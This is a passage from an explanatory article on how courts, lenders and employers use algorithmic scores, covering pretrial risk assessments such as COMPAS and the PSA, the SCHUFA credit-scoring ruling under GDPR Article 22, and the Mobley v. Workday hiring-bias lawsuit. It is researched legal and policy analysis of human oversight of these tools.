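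Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes large changes to an approved system with much less scrutiny than the original received. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the software has proved safe.

Utah has acted on some of the criticism about liability. The state's slides mention changes to Doctronic's terms and conditions to clarify who is liable. In October, the state approved another renewal pilot, by August AI. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the August AI agreement has clearer liability provisions and requires outside evaluation.

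## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Utah's reviewing doctors are supposed to have a smaller role once the software has proved reliable, but the law permanently gives the decision to judges who use risk scores. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person may go home until trial. The judge usually chooses between release on a promise to return and cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out. A defendant who can't pay may spend months in jail before any conviction.

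### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Developers build a pretrial risk score from records of people whom courts released in the past. They look for facts, such as earlier convictions, that were associated with missing a court date or being arrested again, and give each fact a number of points. A new defendant's score is the sum of their points. In the version that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

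Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It is based on criminal history and age but not race or gender, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. The PSA uses nine inputs to produce a score of 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

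A separate set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules, so one county may recommend release for a defendant whom another would hold for cash bail. Like the bank's 10% limit, the rules reflect a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and data on past defendants can't settle that question.

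A risk score also doesn't show whether bail would help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types: those who wouldn't offend with or without bail, those who would offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom bail would lead to offend, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A risk score predicts only what happens if the judge releases the defendant. It can't separate defendants whom bail would stop from those who would offend anyway, so the judge has to guess.

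### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), is about sentencing, but it depends on the judge keeping the decision, which also matters for bail. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied.

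Loomis's presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

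Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the supplier, Northpointe, kept its formula secret. He also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account and that data about groups could not justify an individual sentence. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that the scores drew on, and that using gender made the scores more accurate. On individual sentencing, it held that a judge could consider a score as one factor among several and should disregard it if it didn't fit the defendant. The court cited a state manual under which corrections staff are expected to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

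The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
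2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

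A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not how often or in which direction, and so can't easily tell what to do about them. The FDA would probably treat medical software this opaque as a device, because a doctor couldn't review the basis of its advice. The Wisconsin court accepted the opacity and relied on the judge's discretion instead.

The evidence that the judge had used his discretion was his own statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. Nobody else could check his statement, and he was defending his own decision. If it was true, the scores did not affect the sentence, so the case did not test what happens when they do.

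Two justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though it is hard for an outsider to tell which a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson said that the court didn't understand how COMPAS worked and had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

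### Kentucky's release recommendations

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, hoping to keep fewer low-risk people in jail. The share of defendants whom judges released without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), citing research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial. Some of those released without bail would presumably have paid it. She concludes that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

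Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found something similar in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, they report that the reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Virginia's judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but they used the scores less over time and were lenient with young defendants with high scores.

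Judges who are lenient with young defendants are not necessarily misjudging their risk. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but a judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a risk score does not measure what a defendant deserves.

Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, separated the effect of Kentucky's recommendations from the effect of its risk scores. Judges already saw how risky a defendant was, and in June 2011 they also began receiving a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Defendants with 13 points are almost as risky as those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Albright could therefore compare defendants near this cutoff before and after the change.

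Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%. A 2024 draft put the increase at 50%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient with 50 out of 100 such defendants, they were now lenient with 65 to 70. This is compatible with Stevenson's results, because Albright studied only cases near the cut-off in the first two years.

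In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, so Black defendants benefited less. Judges may have responded to other differences between the cases, such as the charges, but a recommendation that judges can override doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

### How a recommendation protects a judge

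Albright (2024) explains the main result by the consequences of mistakes for judges. If a judge releases a man who then commits a violent crime, the victim and the local newspaper can trace the crime to that decision, but nobody can show that it was a mistake to demand bail from a man who would have caused no trouble. Judges therefore have a reason to be too strict. A recommendation to release gives them what Albright calls "reputational cover", because they can point out that they followed the official advice.

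A simple calculation shows how this could change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Let p be the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, c the cost to the judge if that happens, and k the cost to the judge of demanding bail. A judge who considers only these costs will release the defendant if:

p × c < k

If k is 1 and c is 20, the judge releases only defendants whose risk is below 5%. If the recommendation halves c to 10, the limit rises to 10%, and the judge now releases a defendant whose risk is 8%.

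The data show that decisions changed, but not why. Judges may have followed the recommendations to avoid blame. They may also have done so because a recommendation saves time and shows what the legislature wants. Albright says only that the results are consistent with the blame explanation. That explanation also fits experiments in which mock jurors were somewhat more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if the AI had missed it too.

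If Albright is right, the recommendation affects both what the judge decides and how much blame the judge faces if the decision turns out badly. In Kentucky this may have been good because it offset judges' tendency to protect themselves by demanding bail. If the system recommended bail too often, the same effect would push judges toward demanding it, since rejecting the advice would expose them to more blame than before.

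### The Dane County trial

Kosuke Imai of Harvard University and his colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that assignment lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The researchers calculated a PSA recommendation for every case but randomly chose which recommendations the judge would see. The judge made every decision, and defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the PSA.

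Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts show how often the judge required cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release without cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

When the judge saw the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), decisions moved towards it, whether it was for or against cash bail. But the judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, and the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the judge a 0.83 share of responsibility for the decisions made with the PSA. The share without the PSA is 0.91 rather than 1 because the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations both depend on the defendant's criminal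 record.

#### How to count mistakes nobody can see

To find out whether the PSA improved judges' decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which is easy to observe. The other is requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe this second mistake, because the judge didn't release that person without bail.

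Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 defendants and that an unknown number, N, in each would behave well if released. Without the PSA, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave well, so the judge has required bail needlessly from N − 600. With the PSA, the judge releases 740, of whom 605 behave well, so the number of needless bail decisions is N − 605. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them. The PSA has prevented 5 needless bail decisions and reduced bad releases from 150 to 135.

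The PSA alone is harder to evaluate, because a judge made the final decision in every case. Where the PSA and the judge agreed, both were right or both were wrong. Where the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome shows which was right. For the remaining 9% of cases, in which the judge required bail against the PSA's advice, the researchers reported the range between the PSA's best and worst possible results.

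#### Judge, score and both together

The judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have needlessly required bail from many more people, especially non-white defendants. Its rate of bad releases was not significantly different from the judge's. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

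How much this counts against the PSA depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge clearly better than the PSA alone unless a bad release is more than about three times as bad as a needless demand for bail. Many people would consider a violent crime much worse than that, even though needless bail can mean weeks in jail. Above that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

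Counting both mistakes equally also produces odd results when the outcome is rare. Under that count, requiring bail reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half the people who receive it would otherwise have committed violence. Because only 5% of the defendants went on to commit a new violent offence, releasing everyone would probably have led to fewer mistakes than following either the judge or the PSA, but few people would choose that rule for this reason.

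An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but no substantial change in racial differences.

These results come from one county and about 40% of the cases in the trial. A judge who sees the PSA in half the cases may learn which factors affect its scores and apply that knowledge to the other cases, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* uses simulations based on this trial to show that this kind of learning can shift the estimates.

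#### Are overrides usually right?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare a judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people, so they test which is better at picking the safest defendants. The Dane County analysis also includes the effect of the county's rules, which recommended bail for more than a third of defendants. The PSA may rank defendants well and still perform worse than a judge if the county sets the wrong cutoff for recommending bail.

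### New evidence from Utah and New York

Imai and colleagues have since run a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Utah's judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they look up, but hear nothing from the defendant or a lawyer.

The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of cases. The paper's figures imply that judges required cash bail in about 80% of those cases when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% when they had. Across all cases, the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18% to 24% when judges saw the recommendation. The recommendations evidently had some effect, but judges still rejected most of those that favoured release. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane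 County and far more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah, a difference that reflects the local judges and rules as much as the score.

The trial also gives a hint about whether judges see something that the recommendation misses. These are the shares of defendants whom police arrested again within two years, among those whose judge had not seen the PSA:

| PSA recommendation | Judge released | Judge required cash bail |
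|---|---|---|
| Release | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| No release | 17.4% | 23.1% |

Within each row, defendants whom judges required to post bail were more likely to be arrested again. Judges may have picked out the riskier defendants. But a single recommendation covers a range of scores, so judges may simply have noticed which defendants had longer criminal records. Bail itself might also have made some people more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues caution that the raw rates can't show how often judges were right.

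Other recent work also finds that judges use scores selectively. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A Data Collaborative for Justice study, described in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025), found that New York City judges do not follow or depart from the recommendations consistently across races.

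### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many governments now require a person to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use, and European law limits decisions that software makes alone. Green (2021) surveys 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that they make matters worse. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can defend a tool it has never properly tested by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the agency and the supplier then avoid blame for any harm the tool causes.

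*Loomis* fits the second objection closely. Because the judge had discretion, the court approved the use of a secret formula that nobody had validated in Wisconsin. The court's warnings might make a judge more careful without making the scores more accurate, and Northpointe didn't have to disclose or improve anything.

The evidence for the first objection is more mixed. Judges rejected about a quarter of all recommendations in Dane County and around half in Utah, so automation bias is not the main problem in these courts. But overrides are useful only if they correct mistakes, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides did not. In Kentucky, overrides also fell more heavily on Black defendants. So Green's conclusion that oversight fails to correct the algorithm may be right for most judges, even though they often override it.

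Defenders of judicial discretion reply that judges know things the score leaves out. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* notes that many tools gather no information about housing, work, drug use or mental health, which judges often consider. If a judge learns at a hearing that a defendant missed court because she was in hospital, the judge has good reason to discount that part of her score. And the Dane County judge did at least as well as the PSA on every measure where the data were conclusive.

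Judges may have more information than an algorithm and still use it poorly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites British research in which a few facts, taken in a fixed order, were enough to model judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly follow simple rules, the details of a defendant's life may make little difference to their decisions. Dyevre also reports that some judges do better than the algorithm, possibly because they make better use of the extra information. That supports giving those judges discretion, but a rule requiring human oversight gives it to all judges.

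The other part of the reply is that judges must give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal. A risk score can't be cross-examined, and Northpointe would not explain its scores. Requiring reasons helps because an appeal court can overturn a sentence that rests on a false fact or an improper factor. Reasons are less useful for showing how much a score influenced the judge. Loomis's judge gave several reasons for ruling out probation, but a higher court still had to take his word that the COMPAS scores made no difference.

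Green would make institutions, rather than individual officials, the main check on algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. For a bail score, this would mean running a trial like Dane County's before a statewide launch and publishing how often judges were right to override the score. Such trials take years, and the contrast between Dane County and Utah suggests that results from one place may not hold in another. But they can detect a pattern of bad overrides across thousands of cases, which no defendant could prove by appealing a single decision.

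## Credit scores and job screening as decisions in themselves

Judges in Wisconsin and Utah rejected many of the recommendations they saw, but German banks refuse almost every consumer whose credit score is too low, according to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that if lenders rely that heavily on a score, the company that calculates it has already made a decision about the borrower.

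### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders predictions of whether a consumer will repay. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the others in the group did. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the court case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong.

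SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method. It would not tell her which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the credit score fell under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it did if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

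Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to an outcome that meets three conditions:

1. It is a "decision".
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (the automated use of personal data to assess such things as someone's finances, reliability or performance at work).
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

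On the first condition, the CJEU noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that its preamble uses the word broadly, so a calculated probability of repayment could count as one. No one disputed the second condition, because SCHUFA's computers calculate the scores. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. The score therefore significantly affects the loan applicant, even if the lender issues the refusal.

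A bank therefore can't keep a score outside Article 22 just by having an officer click "decline". The CJEU's test depends on how lenders use the score, whereas the FDA's rule for medical software depends on what the software is for. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had already warned that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks as fully automated ones, in part because of automation bias.

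### The gap between lender and agency

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made the decision. The lender might owe it but generally would not have it. OQ would then have a right she could not use against either company.

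One objection is that a score alone doesn't determine who is refused, because the lender sets the limit. A bank with a 15% limit would have approved the electrician, whose estimated risk of default was 12%, and the score's supplier has no say in that limit.

The CJEU's reasoning still works well for the right to information, because only the supplier can explain why the figure is 12%. It works less well for the right to contest the decision, because the supplier can correct a wrong entry in her record but can't lend her the money. She may need rights against both companies, and the ruling does not stop her from arguing that the bank's refusal was also an automated decision.

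### Proving that a lender relied on the score

The CJEU did not have to measure how strongly lenders rely on scores, because the Wiesbaden court had already put the words "draws strongly" into its question. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on that court's description. The judgment also requires the score to play "a determining role", but sets no percentage for either phrase.

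The facts could be much less clear in another case. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants who score below its cut-off and 20% of those who score above it. The bank appears to rely heavily on the score, but it could reply that people with low scores also tend to have low incomes, and that it would have refused most of them anyway.

Comparing applicants just below and just above the cut-off, as Albright did with bail recommendations in Kentucky, would give better evidence. If the bank refuses 90% of those just below and 30% of those just above, the score strongly affects its decisions. If it refuses 35% and 30%, the score has little effect.

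A borrower like OQ can't make such a comparison, because she knows only about her own application. The bank has the records of its refusals, and the agency may never learn what happened after it sent the score. A regulator could ask both for their data, but someone would first have to persuade it to investigate.

The test is also awkward for the agency, because the same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and only information at one that doesn't. An agency with thousands of customers can hardly find out how each one uses its scores, so its safest course may be to treat every score as a decision.

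Even a score that counts as a decision may be lawful under one of the exceptions. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one. Germany's data protection act sets conditions for using credit scores, such as barring lenders from using a score calculated only from address data. The Wiesbaden court doubted that rules on using a score also authorise an agency to calculate it. The CJEU added that any national exception must include safeguards, such as sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and a right to human intervention.

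### Later changes in the EU and the UK

In February 2025 the CJEU dealt with OQ's other obstacle, trade secrecy, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used the personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of information for their own customers.

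An agency can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA could therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold as secret.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Under the current wording, a lender that claims automation was necessary for a contract can expect the objection that an employee could have assessed the application. The proposed text would remove that objection by allowing a decision to count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then use the contract exception more easily, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

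The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Companies may now make most of their significant decisions about people by automated means without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest it.

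The UK rule treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The company must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. A loan officer's review would probably not be meaningful if the officer has nine seconds for each refusal, but it probably would be if the officer reads the file and has the power to approve the loan, in which case the bank would not owe the applicant these safeguards.

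It remains unclear whether a credit score can be a decision in itself under the UK rule. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

Under the UK rule, the electrician's main protection would come after the refusal. She could ask for a person to review her case, and she could explain that her bankruptcy came from a single hospital bill. That would help only if she knew about the right, used it and reached someone with the authority to change the result.

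### When a recruiter sees 20 of 1,000 applicants

A lender usually sees credit scores one applicant at a time, but hiring software often ranks a whole group of applicants, and a low enough rank then works like an automatic rejection.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them. The employer decides that its recruiter will read only the top 20 applications, and the software's ranking determines which 20 she reads. If she invites 10 of those applicants to interview, she has rejected the other 10, and the software alone has rejected 980.

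If 30 of the 1,000 applicants would have been excellent and the ranking puts 12 of them in the top 20, even a perfect recruiter who sees only those 20 will miss the other 18, because the ranking has already excluded them.

The recruiter can't easily correct an unfair ranking either. Suppose 400 of the applicants are 40 or older and 600 are younger, and the top 20 includes 4 older applicants and 16 younger ones. An older applicant then has a 1% chance of reaching the recruiter, and a younger one 2.7%. If she treats the two groups on her list alike and invites half of each, 0.5% of all older applicants and 1.3% of all younger ones get an interview. An older applicant's chance is still three-eighths of a younger one's.

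An employer could check for missed candidates by asking the recruiter to read a random sample of applications from below the cut-off. If she reads 50 of the 980 and would have interviewed 5 of those applicants, about 98 people below the cut-off are probably worth interviewing. Without the sample, she may think the ranking works well because the 20 people she sees are good.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses a system and neglecting the person it assesses. The criticism fits this example, because training the recruiter to resist automation bias would improve her choice among the 20 but would not help the other applicants.

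### One hiring tool in three processes

How much a ranking decides also depends on where in the hiring process an employer uses it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) analyses a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering adopting. Candidates answer the tool's questions in a chat. The software scores each answer separately, then combines the scores to rank the candidates. It does not use CVs.

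In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and the hiring manager each scored every application from 1 to 4. They then met to agree on a shortlist for personality tests and interviews. The researchers modelled three ways of adding the tool:

| What the tool does | What people do before the interviews | Who rejects the lower-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Checks mandatory requirements | Score the remaining candidates and agree on a shortlist | The recruiter and the manager |
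| Also scores and ranks the candidates | Agree on a shortlist with the ranking in front of them | The recruiter and the manager, influenced by the ranking |
| Also applies a cut-off | Nothing | The tool |

In the second process, the meeting still happens, but the recruiter and manager no longer bring their own scores. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means opening candidates' answers one by one. Brännström and colleagues therefore expect this process to encourage automation bias. In the third, people use real judgment about the candidates above the cut-off but cannot reconsider anyone below it.

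The researchers also listed questions that people need to answer to do their jobs properly. One of the hiring manager's questions was whether she could take responsibility for a decision, given how it was reached. She could in the existing process, but in the third process she could not do so for candidates below the cut-off, because she would have no part in rejecting them. She would still formally answer for the appointment.

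The existing process was also flawed, because nobody formally recorded the reasons for a shortlist. An unsuccessful candidate who appealed could not find out whether the meeting had followed the procedure. The tool stores answers and scores, which would let candidates check this at least in part. Such a tool can give an employer better records of its decisions while also reducing its staff's influence over them.

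Those records were less complete than they looked. The supplier sent a minority of interviews to outside human assessors, and the recruiter's screen did not show which candidates the assessors had scored. The assessors judged the interview as a whole, while the software judged each answer separately. A recruiter who made allowances for the software's weaknesses could have been correcting a human assessor's judgment. After the assessment, the municipality required the supplier to disclose which scores came from people and began recording its own informal decisions.

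The study covers one municipality and models the tool before its introduction, so it shows who could affect each rejection but not how recruiters would behave. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, though the firm received no money for the research.

### A supplier's "intended use"

In a companion analysis, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examine the tool in recruitment for jobs with many applicants. They report that the supplier defined the tool's intended use as supporting recruiters, who would make the decisions.

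Recruiters could open each candidate's answers and see the score for each one, which is more than many systems offer. But they could not change a score or reorder the ranking. A recruiter who disagreed with the ranking would have to read the answers and keep her own list. With several hundred candidates and a deadline, she might well accept the ranking, although the supplier's documents would still describe the decision as hers.

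Brännström and colleagues conclude that the stated use promotes human oversight but also defers responsibility, whether or not the supplier intends this. They argue that a company that supplies information for people's decisions keeps some responsibility for the outcome. They suggest that the company could state more precisely what it is responsible for, such as the accuracy of its scores.

The supplier can't control whether an employer reads 20 applications or 200, but it does control whether recruiters can edit scores and whether they can search the answers of low-ranked candidates. Dividing responsibility by control would make the employer answerable for the cut-off and the workload, and the supplier for the scores and the interface.

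The supplier's own tests had detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most common scoring models. This is useful evidence about the scores, but it does not show that the whole hiring process is fair, because the tests did not cover the outside assessors or how recruiters used the ranking.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether a software supplier can be legally responsible when its customers reject job applicants. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for over 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features and has received no offers. Four other applicants over 40 joined him with similar accounts. So far, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

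Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims rest on disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it to.

Software can disadvantage applicants of a particular age or race without using either as an input. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program learned to reject women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's staff had done. A hiring tool that learns from a company's past choices could repeat them, and details such as a graduation year can reveal an applicant's age. Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias.

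#### The supplier as the employer's agent

Mobley argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him. He does not claim that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out. American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and he argues that Workday's customers delegated to its tools work that employers used to do themselves, including rejecting applicants.

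Judge Lin allowed this theory to proceed in 2024, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasons. The complaint alleges that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria by rote. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones. Software used only in that way would not make its supplier the employer's agent.

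The municipality's tool shows where such a line might fall. It applies the employer's rule when it rejects everyone without a required licence, but makes its own assessment when it rates how well a candidate's answer shows competence. Many products do both, and an employer may adjust the weights, so a court will often have to work out how much the employer and the vendor each contributed to a rejection.

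Workday defends itself by saying that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, in a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. It has also told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, and that employers can switch off or ignore its AI features.

One of those features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Judge Lin did not accept that such ratings fall outside the case just because an employer makes the final choice. She wrote that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically, so a person rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

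Her reasoning places the possible harm earlier than the SCHUFA ruling does. OQ's score counted as a decision because lenders nearly always followed it. In Mobley's case, the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even to an applicant who would not have got the job anyway. How much weight each employer gave the ratings is irrelevant to whether they disadvantage older people as a group, though it could matter later, when an individual asks for damages.

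Suing the supplier has practical advantages for applicants. An applicant rejected by 100 employers would otherwise need to bring 100 cases, and each employer could see only its own applicants, while a supplier may be able to detect a pattern across all of them. However, Workday could end up paying for its customers' choices, such as ignoring everyone with a "fair" rating. Employers might also check the tools less carefully if they expect the supplier to be blamed, although the agency theory does not remove their liability.

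#### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over could choose to join if they had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a low bar. The judge asked whether he had made substantial allegations of a common policy and left the evidence for later. Workday objected that the group could be enormous, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period.

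The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's claims in a brief, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records. President Trump has since issued an executive order against the EEOC's use of disparate impact, but private plaintiffs still rely on disparate impact, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

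Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all. Two federal appeals courts had reached the same conclusion, according to HR Dive, but Judge Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the judge did dismiss some claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, but let them try again. The judge also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either illness.

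*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the applicants asked for class status on their claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether that design has a discriminatory effect.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November. *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports its argument that the tools did not affect all applicants in the same way. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* adds that the company wants the judge to break up the existing age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that most of its customers never used the skills-matching feature,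 and that the plaintiffs have not shown that Workday made hiring decisions for customers. Judge Lin plans to hear arguments on class status in March 2027.

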